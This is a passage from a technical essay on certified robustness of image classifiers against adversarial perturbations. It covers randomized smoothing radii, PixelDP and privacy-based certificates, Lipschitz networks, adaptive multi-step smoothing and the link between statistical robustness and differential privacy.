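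The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result of 1933 about statistical tests, gives the answer. Rank all images z by the ratio of Y's density to X's. Fill the region with the images where the ratio is lowest, and stop when the region has probability p_A under X. Any other region of the same probability must leave out some low-ratio images and include some high-ratio ones. Swapping these, in equal amounts of probability under X, would lower the probability under Y. For two Gaussians the ratio is

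$$\frac{\mu_Y(z)}{\mu_X(z)}=\exp\!\left(\frac{v\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|v\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

It depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. The worst "panda" region is therefore a half-space, everything on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to v. Along that direction X is an ordinary normal variable, so the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The attack moves the centre towards the boundary by ‖v‖, which leaves "panda" with probability at least

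$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|v\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

For the runner-up, the worst region is a half-space on the far side, and its probability rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖v‖/σ). The top label stays ahead if the first expression exceeds the second. Since Φ is increasing, we can compare what stands inside the brackets, and the certified radius is

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

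With two labels Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −Φ⁻¹(p_A), so R is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), exactly the distance from x to the boundary of the worst half-space.

Cohen and colleagues bound the two labels' probabilities separately, as PixelDP does, but this doesn't loosen their certificate. The two half-spaces lie at opposite ends of the same line and don't overlap as long as p_A + p_B ≤ 1. A single classifier can therefore assign one label to each half-space, and the same attack reaches both bounds.

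### Tight for the votes, loose for a given network

The radius is tight, meaning that no larger one can be proved from p_A and p_B alone. For any change longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same two probabilities whose smoothed label changes. For the same reason, the certified set can't be extended beyond the ball in any direction.

For a particular network, the true radius may be much larger. In one example, the input is a point on a line, σ = 1, and the base classifier returns "gibbon" between −0.524 and 0.524 and "panda" everywhere else. At the input 0, noise lands outside the interval 60% of the time, so the smoothed label is "panda" and R is Φ⁻¹(0.6), or 0.25. The probability of "panda" is lowest at 0 and rises in either direction, so the smoothed label never changes and the true radius is infinite. Cohen and colleagues proved that an example like this exists for every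 certified radius, however small. But if the base classifier is linear with two labels, R is always the exact distance to its boundary.

A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the program will answer. Near the edge of the radius, the top label may get barely more than half of the votes, and a program that runs the network a limited number of times has to abstain when the count is too close. An attacker can use this to force abstentions, but can force a wrong label only with the small probability of error that the sampling allows.

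### The three radii compared

The appendix to Cohen and colleagues' paper restates PixelDP's certificate as a formula for the radius. Solving the certificate condition for δ and putting the result into the classical Gaussian formula gives

$$R_{\text{PixelDP}}=\sup_{0<\varepsilon\le\min\left(1,\;\frac12\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}\right)}\frac{\sigma\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2\ln\dfrac{1.25\,(1+e^{\varepsilon})}{p_A-e^{2\varepsilon}p_B}}}.$$

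For p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1 the best ε is about 0.94. The fraction inside the logarithm is then 18.2, the square root is 2.41, and the radius is 0.39σ. The Neyman–Pearson radius is Φ⁻¹(0.9)σ, or 1.28σ. (For the Rényi certificate it is safer to use Li and colleagues' own formula, because the appendix misprints the exponent 1/(1 − α) as 1 − α.) The same calculation for three levels of confidence gives:

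| p_A and p_B | PixelDP | Rényi divergence | Neyman–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.14σ | 0.42σ | 0.52σ |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.39σ | 1.03σ | 1.28σ |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.55σ | 1.91σ | 2.33σ |

At the edge of PixelDP's radius in the middle row, the top label still has a probability of at least 81%, so the attacker is far from changing the prediction.

PixelDP's radius of 0.39σ uses ε = 0.94 and δ = 0.069. For the same pair, replacing the classical Gaussian formula with Balle and Wang's exact condition doubles the radius to 0.79σ. The exact condition also changes the best pair to ε = 0 and δ = 0.4, which gives 1.05σ, slightly more than the Rényi certificate. The remaining increase to 1.28σ comes from using limits that both labels can reach together. The crude classical formula therefore accounts for most of the gap, and privacy theory itself can recover the tight radius, as work from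 2024 does.

### What the tighter bound certified

To certify an image, Cohen and colleagues ran the network 100 times to guess the top label and another 100,000 times to find a lower limit for p_A, with at most a 0.1% chance of error. They set p_B to 1 − p_A, which is cautious but weakens the certificate only slightly when most of the remaining runs give the same label. Certifying each ImageNet image took 110 seconds on the graphics card they used.

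The certified radius grows slowly with the number of runs. Even if all votes agree, 300 runs can certify a radius of at most 2.0σ at this level of confidence, and 100,000 runs can certify at most 3.8σ.

On ImageNet they certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. The 49% came from a network with σ = 0.25, for which PixelDP's formula would have certified no predictions beyond a radius of 0.14. Their summary table lists the 19% under σ = 0.5, but that noise level cannot certify a radius above 1.9. The detailed results show that the 19% came from the network with σ = 1.0, which has an ordinary accuracy of 44%, compared with 57% for the σ = 0.5 network.

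These radii are just about large enough to cover the kind of attack that made a network classify a panda as a gibbon. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image by one step of 1/255 moves the image by 1.52 in the 2-norm, and the network with σ = 0.5 certified 29% of images at a radius of 1.5.

### Other noise and other norms

In a later version of their paper, Li and colleagues concede that the Neyman–Pearson radius is larger. They argue that the analysis is hard to extend to other norms because it requires noise with the same distribution in every direction, but others soon extended it.

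Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using f-Divergences*, generalised the Rényi approach to f-divergences, which average a convex function of the ratio between two densities. They consider all distributions within a given divergence of the original noise distribution, instead of handling every shifted one directly, and look for the one least favourable to the top label. This turns certification into a small convex optimisation problem for any noise whose divergences one can bound.

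Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, asked which noise suits which norm. For attacks in the 1-norm the best shape is a cube, and the proof for uniform noise is short. Add to every pixel value an independent number drawn uniformly between −λ and λ. The noisy image is then uniform on a cube with sides of 2λ, and an attack v shifts the cube. The share of the cube that still overlaps with the original is

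$$\prod_i\left(1-\frac{|v_i|}{2\lambda}\right)\;\ge\;1-\frac{\|v\|_1}{2\lambda}.$$

When the noise is uniform on [−λ, λ] in each coordinate, shifting the input by v changes any label's probability by at most the fraction of the noise distribution that no longer overlaps the original. The most likely label, with probability p_A, therefore stays ahead of the runner-up, with probability p_B, while ‖v‖₁ < λ(p_A − p_B). At p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, this radius is 1.39 standard deviations of the noise, compared with 1.14 for the tight radius under Laplace noise.

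Uniform noise is a poor choice for privacy. Some noisy images are possible for x and impossible for x′, so no finite ε works with δ = 0, and with some probability the output reveals which of the two was the original. This disclosure is not a problem for certification, which depends on the classifier's average vote. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* compares certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. At a 1-norm radius of 0.5, a sharper certificate for Laplace noise gains about five percentage points over PixelDP's, and uniform noise gains about fourteen. At a radius of 2.5, both Laplace certificates fall to about 10%, the level of guessing, while uniform noise still certifies 31.9%.

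### Why the ∞-norm costs a factor of √d

Changing each of d pixel values by r moves an image by r√d in the 2-norm, so a 2-norm radius of R covers an ∞-norm radius of R/√d. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so √d is about 55 and a 2-norm radius of 1.0 covers changes of up to 4.6/255 per value. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, √d is about 388 and the same radius covers changes of up to 0.66/255 per value, which is less than one step of an 8-bit image.

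Changing the shape of the noise does not avoid the loss if the noise is independent from value to value. Suppose it has standard deviation σ, and the attacker brightens every value by r. A base classifier might average all d values and compare the result with a threshold. Averaging shrinks the noise to σ/√d but leaves the shift of r intact, so this classifier reliably detects the attack once r is several times σ/√d. The certificate has to hold for every base classifier with the observed votes, including this one, so σ must grow in proportion to r√d. Covering a change of 8/255 per value on ImageNet, with p_A = 0.9, would take Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 9.5, more than nine times a pixel's full range. Yang and colleagues proved more generally that, in high dimensions, no certificate based on vote probabilities alone can guarantee useful accuracy at ∞-norm radii much above the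 order of 1/√d.

Higher resolution doesn't necessarily reduce the ∞-norm radius. Cohen and colleagues point out that averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels halves the noise, so an image with twice the width and height can tolerate twice the noise and get twice the 2-norm radius. Since √d also doubles, the ∞-norm radius stays the same.

The loss is tolerable on small images. A change of 2/255 per value on CIFAR-10 has a 2-norm of at most 0.43, and Cohen and colleagues certified 43% of the images at a radius of 0.5, which covers it. This was well below the 63.6% that Wong and colleagues had guaranteed against the same change in 2018, but better-trained Gaussian classifiers later matched that result.

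### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Smoothing and Lipschitz networks now give the best certificates in the 2-norm, and Lipschitz networks use no noise. A Lipschitz constant is what privacy researchers call a sensitivity. When the sign of a network's score f(x) decides between two labels, and the score's Lipschitz constant is at most K, no change to x smaller than |f(x)|/K can alter the label. Multiplying the layers' sensitivities together can overestimate the network's sensitivity. *LipNeXt* avoids this by building the layers from orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths, so that the product stays at 1 and the network still learns something useful.

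On CIFAR-10, its largest version, trained with additional computer-generated images, classifies 92.7% of unattacked images correctly and certifies 81.7% at a radius of 0.14, 68.6% at 0.28 and 55.8% at 0.42. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 61% at 0.25. Some of the progress comes from the generated images, which add as many as eight percentage points of certified accuracy according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of such networks. The review also reports that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points. These gains will not continue indefinitely, because each one requires twice as much data as the last.

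ImageNet is a different story:

| Network | Accuracy without attack | 2-norm radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP, 2018 | 68.3% | 0.09 | 59% |
| Cohen and colleagues, σ = 0.25, 2019 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| Cohen and colleagues, σ = 0.5, 2019 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| *LipNeXt*, trained for small radii, 2026 | 57.0% | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| *LipNeXt*, trained for large radii, 2026 | 41.0% | 1.0 | 22.4% |

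With two billion parameters, *LipNeXt* beats the previous best Lipschitz network at radius 1.0 by eight points, but is still well behind a smoothed network from 2019. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) have since improved smoothing in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*. They put a diffusion model in front of an existing classifier to remove the noise, and certified 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. Lipschitz networks have the advantage of providing a certificate from a single run, with no chance of a sampling error.

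Neither of the two leading families of methods relies on a privacy argument. *Position* (2025), a paper on what certificates mean for security, lists differential privacy, Rényi divergence and worst-case analysis as three ways to certify a smoothed classifier, and reports that worst-case analysis performs best. The two leading families are more alike than they appear, because adding noise also produces a function with a known sensitivity. Cohen and colleagues note that later work proved this for Gaussian noise: if p(x) is the probability of a label under the noise, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the base classifier. Their certified radius follows from this bound in one line.

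## 2024: differential privacy returns to certify defences with several steps

Since 2019, the half-space argument had given the best possible radius without differential privacy, but only for defences that add noise to the image once. In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) wanted to read the image several times and use each noisy reading to decide how to take the next. Privacy researchers already had rules for such sequences, because analysts often choose their next query after seeing the answer to the last. Lyu and colleagues, who include PixelDP's first author, Mathias Lecuyer, used those rules, but first they had to tighten PixelDP's proof.

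### Trade-off curves

The 2024 work used f-differential privacy, which Dong, Roth and Su introduced in 2019. It measures privacy by how well someone who knows two neighbouring inputs, x and x′, can tell from one output of the mechanism which input produced it. Let α be the probability of guessing x′ when the input was x, and β the probability of guessing x when the input was x′. Always guessing x gives α = 0 and β = 1. Guessing by coin toss also gives α + β = 1.

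The trade-off curve of two output distributions gives the smallest β that any guessing rule can achieve for each α:

$$T\big(M(x),M(x')\big)(\alpha)=\inf\{\beta_\phi:\ \alpha_\phi\le\alpha\},$$

where φ ranges over all guessing rules. A mechanism M is f-differentially private if, for all neighbouring inputs, this curve lies on or above a given function f. If f(α) = 1 − α, the output is no help at all in guessing. If f is zero everywhere, the guarantee is empty.

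For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and inputs a distance r apart, the best rule is to guess x′ whenever the output lies beyond some threshold on the line from x to x′. To keep the first error at α, the threshold has to be Φ⁻¹(1 − α) standard deviations from x. The guesser then misses x′ whenever the noise around x′ falls short of the threshold, which has probability

$$G_\mu(\alpha)=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\mu\big),\qquad \mu=\frac r\sigma .$$

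At r = σ, a guesser who accepts α = 0.05 still misses x′ 74% of the time.

A single (ε, δ) pair gives a cruder picture. The outputs that lead to the guess x′ form a set with probability α under x and 1 − β under x′. Applying the privacy inequality to this set and to its complement gives

$$\beta\ge 1-\delta-e^{\varepsilon}\alpha\qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta\ge e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\delta-\alpha).$$

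These are two straight lines that touch the Gaussian curve and lie below it everywhere else, so no single pair gives good limits for every probability. Together, the lines from all the valid pairs trace out the whole curve.

### Recovering the radius of 2019

Using a classifier's label as a guessing rule turns the curve into a certificate. As before, let "panda" have probability at least p_A on the image x and every other label at most p_B, and let x′ be any image within the perturbation radius.

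Consider the rule that guesses x′ whenever the label is "gibbon". Its first error is the probability of "gibbon" on x, which is at most p_B. Its second error is therefore at least f(p_B), so "gibbon" has probability at most 1 − f(p_B) on x′. Now take the rule that guesses x′ whenever the label is anything but "panda". Its first error is at most 1 − p_A, and its second error is the probability of "panda" on x′, which is therefore at least f(1 − p_A). No attack within the radius can put "gibbon" ahead if

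$$f(1-p_A)\;\ge\;1-f(p_B).$$

For Gaussian noise, we substitute G_μ for f and use the symmetry of the normal distribution:

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac r\sigma\right)\ge\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\frac r\sigma\right).$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived the same inequality using half-spaces, and solving it for r gives their radius, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Lyu and colleagues kept PixelDP's neighbour relation, noise and use of post-processing, and replaced only the (ε, δ) summary.

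Even the (ε, δ) inequality gives the tight radius with the right ε and δ. At r = 1.28σ, the tight radius for p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Gaussian noise satisfies the inequality with ε = 0.82 and δ = 0.27. If the labels other than "panda" have a combined probability of 0.1 on x, their combined probability on x′ is at most 2.27 × 0.1 + 0.27, or 0.5, so "panda" keeps at least half of the votes.

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the new proof only recovers a known result. Its mathematics also overlaps with that of the 2019 proof, because finding the best guessing rule for Gaussian noise is the same Neyman–Pearson problem.

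### Steps that depend on earlier outputs

The gain comes from composition. Suppose a defence takes a noisy reading m₁ of the image and then a second reading m₂, where m₁ may determine what m₂ measures. Both are Gaussian, with parameters μ₁ and μ₂ fixed in advance. Composition bounds how well someone who sees both readings can tell x from x′.

The best guess depends on the log-ratio of the two readings' probabilities under x′ and under x. This is the log-ratio for m₁ plus the log-ratio for m₂ given m₁. For a Gaussian step whose output shifts by the full amount allowed, the log-ratio is itself normally distributed. Its variance is μ_i², and its mean is −μ_i²/2 if the input was x and +μ_i²/2 if it was x′. The second log-ratio has this distribution whatever m₁ turned out to be, so it is independent of the first. The sum is then normal with variance μ₁² + μ₂² and a mean of minus or plus half that,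 just as for a single Gaussian step with

$$\mu^2=\mu_1^2+\mu_2^2 .$$

(If some values of m₁ lead to a smaller shift in the second step, guessing only becomes harder. The composition theorem of Dong, Roth and Su covers this case.) Repeating the argument for k steps gives μ² = Σμ_i². With μ_i = r/σ_i, the sequence has the same guarantee as one noisy reading with standard deviation 1/√(Σ1/σ_i²), so its certified radius is

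$$r=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k}1/\sigma_i^2}}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Suppose there are two steps with σ₁ = σ₂ = √2·σ. Then 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² = 1/σ², and the radius equals that of one step with noise σ. For σ = 0.5, each reading has noise of about 0.71. If the final label has p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64 whether there is one step or two.

Averaging two independent readings with noise √2σ also produces a reading with noise σ, so two readings fixed in advance are as informative as that single reading. Letting the second reading depend on the first does not reduce the radius for given p_A and p_B, so any improvement in the votes increases it.

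Simply adding up the ε values and the δ values would have given a smaller radius. At r = σ, each of the two steps satisfies the privacy inequality with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.124. Adding these gives ε = 1 and δ = 0.25, but the exact δ for the two steps together at ε = 1 is 0.127.

### A mask against ∞-norm attacks

Lyu and colleagues used the theorem to build a two-step defence for the ∞-norm, where the attacker may change each of the d pixel values by up to r. Ordinary smoothing must treat this as a 2-norm change of r√d, which requires a lot of noise. But much of a photograph is often irrelevant to its label, and dimming the irrelevant part leaves the attacker fewer useful values to change.

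| Stage | What happens | Uses the original image? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy image | add noise with standard deviation σ₁ to x, giving m₁ | yes |
| Mask | a network turns m₁ into a weight between 0 and 1 for each pixel | no, post-processing |
| Masked image | multiply x by the mask w and add fresh, usually smaller noise, giving m₂ | yes |
| Weighted average | combine m₁ and m₂ pixel by pixel | no, post-processing |
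| Label | classify the average | no, post-processing |

Only the two stages that use the original image count towards μ. The second can use x again because, unlike a skip connection, it adds its own noise. An attacker may also try to make the mask dim the panda and keep the bamboo. The certificate covers this too, because μ₁ limits how much the attack can change the distribution of m₁ and thus of the mask.

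The masked image needs less noise because masking shrinks the attack. A change of at most r in pixel value i becomes at most w_i r, so the 2-norm of the whole change is at most r‖w‖₂. Lyu and colleagues therefore set the second noise level to σ₂‖w‖₂/√d, which gives

$$\mu_2=\frac{r\,\|w\|_2}{\sigma_2\,\|w\|_2/\sqrt d}=\frac{r\sqrt d}{\sigma_2}.$$

The mask cancels out. The second step costs the same whatever the first one revealed, as the theorem requires, and the certified radius in the ∞-norm is

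$$r_\infty=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{d\,(1/\sigma_1^2+1/\sigma_2^2)}}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Masking can improve the votes by reducing the noise on the picture, but the factor √d is still there, so the barrier for high-dimensional images remains. Suppose a 32 × 32 picture sits on a 96 × 96 background, and the mask is 1 on the picture and 0 elsewhere. The picture has one ninth of the values, so ‖w‖₂/√d is 1/3. With σ = 1 and the noise split evenly, σ₁ and σ₂ are both 1.41, and the second reading needs noise of only 0.47. The best average gives the first reading a weight of 0.1 and the second 0.9, which leaves noise of 0.45 on the picture. Ordinary smoothing with the same guarantee would leave noise of 1.0 everywhere. If the mask is 1 everywhere, the average also has noise of 1.0, the same as ordinary smoothing.

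### What the mask gained

Lyu and colleagues compared the method with ordinary smoothing on three sets of images, splitting the noise evenly between the two steps each time. The first set was designed to suit it. They placed each CIFAR-10 picture at a random position along the edge of a larger, unrelated background photograph. Besides ordinary smoothing, they tested a mask fixed in training and UniCR, a method that learns the shape of the noise in training. For σ = 1.0, the shares of images classified correctly at radius zero were:

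| Width of the whole image | Ordinary smoothing | Fixed mask | UniCR | Adaptive mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (no background) | 48.0% | 47.3% | 46.1% | 49.3% |
| 48 | 42.5% | 45.1% | 44.3% | 47.6% |
| 64 | 41.3% | 40.0% | 42.2% | 50.4% |
| 96 | 33.8% | 36.9% | 41.3% | 56.3% |

The paper's headline 15-point gain is its lead over UniCR in accuracy at radius zero, in the last row. Accuracy with the adaptive mask rises as the background grows because the picture takes up a smaller share of the image and so gets less noise. However, the level of protection differs between rows. At a width of 96, √d is three times as large as at 32, so the same votes certify only a third of the ∞-norm radius.

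Each figure is an average over three training runs, tested on only 200 images, so differences of a point or two mean little. For σ = 0.5 and a width of 64, the adaptive mask's accuracy is 69.9% in the main text but 65.4% in the appendix, so its lead over the best alternative is either about seven points or less than two. On plain CIFAR-10 images, where there is little to mask, the fixed mask was sometimes better.

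The gains were larger on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs. The task was to decide whether the person's mouth was slightly open, and random cropping put the mouth in a different place each time. At σ = 0.5, accuracy at radius zero rose from 91.0% to 94.3%, but certified accuracy at a radius of 0.004, about one step of an 8-bit image, rose from 45.0% to 79.3%. Certified accuracy rose more because these images have 76,800 values, so certifying a radius of 0.004 requires the top label to win almost 99% of the noisy runs. With less noise around the mouth, many labels that had already won a clear majority of the runs won nearly all of them. A fixed mask hardly helped, because the mouth could be almost anywhere and training left all the mask's weights close to 1.

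On unmodified ImageNet photographs, the improvement was small. The largest reported gain was at σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.001, only about a quarter of an 8-bit step, where certified accuracy rose from 48.9% to 50.5%. At σ = 1.0 and a radius of 0.005, it rose from 21.7% to 23.1%. At σ = 0.25, accuracy at radius zero fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.7%, when the whole system was trained together.

Accuracy without any certificate improved more, from 47.9% to 53.8% at σ = 1.0. Many of the additional correct labels received fewer than half of the votes, and the procedure cannot certify those because it groups all other labels into a single class. Lyu and colleagues suggest that bounding each label's probability separately could make some of them certifiable.

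Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took about 26 seconds, compared with 12 for ordinary smoothing. The mask also does not help against 2-norm attacks. An attacker can put the whole allowed perturbation on pixels with a mask weight of 1, so masking does not shrink the worst attack and the second noise level cannot go down.

### Noise levels chosen along the way

The theorem lets each step's computation depend on earlier outputs, but the step's noise parameter σ_i must be fixed beforehand. Several earlier defences tried to choose the noise level for each image. Lyu and colleagues report that the more flexible ones were unsound because their proofs didn't account for how the choice depended on the image.

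Some of the same researchers removed this restriction a year later. Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, started from a diffusion model, a network that turns pure noise into an image over many steps. At each step the network predicts the finished image, moves part of the way towards it and adds a little fresh noise. Shpilevskiy and colleagues pull each prediction towards the photograph x that they want to classify. The guided prediction is (1 − s) times the network's own plus s times x, with s = 0.8 or 0.9. Every guided step thus reads x and adds Gaussian noise, so it is a private mechanism with

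$$\mu_t=\frac{s\,c_t\,r}{\sigma_t},$$

where c_t is the weight of the predicted image in that step. The network itself sets the noise level σ_t, pixel by pixel, on the basis of earlier outputs.

A privacy filter handles steps whose individual μ_t are not known beforehand. One fixes a total μ in advance, subtracts each step's μ_t² from μ², and stops reading the input before the budget runs out. The whole sequence then satisfies the guarantee for μ. Once guidance stops, all further denoising is post-processing. The final radius is again σ/2 times (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), and it applies to the 2-norm, where the mask had not helped.

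They tested the method on 250 ImageNet photographs. The figures are certified accuracies at radius zero, and "five votes" means that each noisy copy is denoised and classified five times:

| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising (Carlini and colleagues) | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
| Many steps without guidance, five votes (DensePure) | 61.6% | 45.6% | 31.2% |
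| Guided steps, five votes | 60.4% | 46.8% | 32.0% |
| Guided steps, then one-step denoising | 61.2% | 44.8% | 31.2% |

At σ = 1.0, the noisy photograph is still clear enough for one-step denoising to work well, and guidance doesn't improve the result. With more noise, guidance followed by one-step denoising beats one-step denoising alone by 6.4 and 4.4 points. The 1.2-point lead over DensePure is much less convincing because it amounts to three photographs.

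The printed algorithm also differs from the proof, because it starts the budget at 1/σ while the proof requires 1/σ². The two values are equal at σ = 1.0, but at σ = 1.5 the algorithm's budget would be 0.67 instead of 0.44. This is probably a misprint, but if the experiments used it, the noise was too small for the claimed guarantee at exactly the two levels where guidance did better.

### Steps with different kinds of noise

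Gaussian steps are unusually easy to combine because the result is again a Gaussian curve. For other mechanisms, the composed curve depends on the distribution of the summed log-ratios, which rarely has a formula. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) argues that, for this reason, f-differential privacy offers no practical way to compute the composition of a mixture of mechanisms, even though it describes that composition exactly. Lyu and colleagues had pointed to numerical methods for such cases, but all their experiments used Gaussian noise.

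The 2026 paper works with the privacy profile instead, the function δ(ε) that gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. Existing software, such as Google's differential privacy library, can compute an upper bound on the profile of a sequence of mixed steps. The profile then gives back the trade-off curve,

$$f(\alpha)=\sup_{\varepsilon}\,e^{-\varepsilon}\big(1-\delta(\varepsilon)-\alpha\big),$$

where ε may also be negative. Putting this into the condition of Lyu and colleagues shows that the label cannot change if

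$$\max_{\varepsilon}e^{-\varepsilon}\big(p_A-\delta(\varepsilon)\big)+\max_{\varepsilon}e^{-\varepsilon}\big(1-p_B-\delta(\varepsilon)\big)>1 .$$

So the (ε, δ) inequality of PixelDP is back, except that each label now gets the pair that suits it best.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* also shows that a single trade-off curve can give a needlessly weak certificate when neighbouring datasets can differ by more than one kind of change. Suppose an attacker can either add records to a dataset or remove them. Each kind of change has its own curve, and a certificate only needs to hold for each separately. A single curve f has to be convex and lie below all of these curves. Their minimum generally isn't convex, so f has to fall below it in places, which weakens the certificate. This matters for attacks on training data, the paper's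 main subject. It doesn't affect the Gaussian radii above, because two images at the full distance r are already the worst case for every ε.

### Discarding unsure votes

Another way to adapt is to discard the noisy copies on which the classifier is unsure and count votes only among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that the usual radius can then be wrong, even though discarding copies looks like post-processing.

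In their example, the input is a point on a line, σ = 1, and the classifier is confident only about noisy values below −1, which it labels 0, and above 1, which it labels 1. At the input −0.1, label 0 wins 57.6% of the retained votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But by symmetry the label changes at 0, only 0.1 away. The formula fails because the share of noisy copies retained depends on the input, as with redrawing, and the proof bounds the probability of a fixed set of noisy values, not a ratio of two such probabilities.

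Counting the discarded copies in the total fixes the problem. Label 0 then has a probability of 0.184 and label 1 has a probability of 0.136, and the formula gives exactly 0.1. Discarding copies is also harmless if the retained values form a convex set, such as a box, but the two separate tails in the example do not form one.

Khilji and colleagues found the error in AuditVotes, a published defence. With its released CIFAR-10 classifier, the incorrect formula certifies 60.1% of test images at a 2-norm radius of 0.5. The corrected figure is 32.0%, lower than the 39.2% for the same classifier with no votes discarded. They also searched 128 images and confirmed twelve whose label changes inside the radius that AuditVotes would have certified.

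## 2022 to 2026: when the neighbouring inputs are training sets

For images, the definition of robustness was already the privacy inequality, so treating robustness as privacy only required renaming the terms. Robustness in statistics is a weaker property. An estimator is robust if its answer stays accurate when someone corrupts part of its input, which is a real dataset with one record per person.

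The median of seven salaries of 20, 24, 27, 30, 33, 38 and 90 thousand is 30 thousand, and it stays there if the 90 becomes 9,000. But if the person who earns 30 gets a rise to 50, the median becomes 33. Anyone who knows the other six salaries can then use the median to tell the two datasets apart with certainty, so the median is robust but not private.

Dwork and Lei suggested in 2009 that robust estimators were a good starting point for private ones, but their general conversion method lost accuracy. Two groups later independently found a better method, which turns any robust estimator into a private one without examining how it works inside. Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues published it in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (2024, first circulated in 2022), and Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (2023).

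### What contamination robustness leaves out

Asi and colleagues distinguish robustness to contaminated data from differential privacy. Robust estimators can often withstand the corruption of a fixed share of the records, and the median can withstand any share below half. A privacy guarantee is strong when one record changes but weak when many more than 1/ε records change.

In other respects privacy is the stricter requirement, because it must hold for every dataset, while robustness only has to hold for typical samples from a well-behaved distribution. For example, if three salaries are 0 and four are 100, changing one record can move the median from 100 to 0. A statistician studying robustness can ignore such samples because they are rare, but a differentially private method must account for them.

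Robustness also compares answers, while privacy compares distributions of answers. A deterministic estimator that returns 30 on one dataset and 30.01 on its neighbour can be robust, since the two estimates are equally useful, but it fails the privacy test, as the exact lupus count did.

### Scoring answers by the number of records to change

The conversion starts with a robust estimator θ̂ and a tolerance t. It gives each possible answer θ a score, the smallest number of records that one would have to change before the estimator returned something within t of θ:

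$$\text{score}_X(\theta)=\min\{d(X,X'):\ \|\hat\theta(X')-\theta\|\le t\},$$

where d(X, X′) counts the records in which two datasets differ. The mechanism then draws a random answer, with probability proportional to exp(−ε × score).

For the seven salaries, let the possible answers be the whole numbers from 0 to 100, with t = 1 and ε = 1. The answer 31 scores 0, because the median is already within 1 of it. For the median to be within 1 of 36, at least four salaries must be 35 or more. Two already are, so two more must change, and 36 scores 2.

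| Answer | Score | Probability of each answer |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 | 0 | 10.4% |
| 26 to 28, 32 to 34 | 1 | 3.8% |
| 23 to 25, 35 to 39 | 2 | 1.4% |
| 19 to 22, 40 to 91 | 3 | 0.5% |
| 0 to 18, 92 to 100 | 4 | 0.2% |

Changing one record changes every score by at most 1. Suppose X and Y differ in one record, and X′ is the closest dataset to X on which the estimator returns something near θ. We can turn Y into X′ by changing that record to match X and then making the changes that turn X into X′, so the score of θ is at most 1 higher on Y than on X. The same bound holds with X and Y swapped.

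The privacy guarantee follows from this. The probability of θ is exp(−ε × score) divided by the sum of the same expression over all answers. Moving to a neighbouring dataset changes the numerator by a factor of at most e^ε. It changes every term of the sum by at most e^ε too, and so the sum as a whole. The probability therefore changes by at most e^(2ε), and the mechanism is (2ε, 0)-differentially private. (Asi and colleagues put ε/2 in the exponent, which makes the guarantee ε.)

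In the example, the rise from 30 to 50 lowers the probability of the answer 30 from 10.4% to 3.1%, a factor of 3.3. The guarantee allows a factor of up to e² ≈ 7.4.

### Robustness pays for accuracy

The privacy proof does not use the robustness of the median, so the same construction makes the mean, or any other function of the data, private. The answers may be useless, though. If a record can hold any number, changing one record can move the mean anywhere. Every answer then scores 0 or 1, and the mechanism chooses almost at random no matter how many records there are.

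More data makes the mechanism more accurate for the median. With seven records, it returns an answer between 29 and 31 only 31% of the time. If 101 people earn each of the seven salaries, at least 51 records would have to change for the median to fall outside that range. The mechanism then returns an answer within it about 99% of the time, even with ε = 0.1 in the exponent.

Hopkins and colleagues prove this in general. Robustness guarantees that any answer reachable with only a few changes is close to the truth. There can be far more answers further away, especially when the answer has many coordinates, but they need more changes, and each change multiplies their probability by e^(−ε). The dataset has to be large enough for this penalty to outweigh their number.

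To estimate the mean of a d-dimensional Gaussian to within α, with failure probability β and a mean known to lie within R of the origin, it is enough to have

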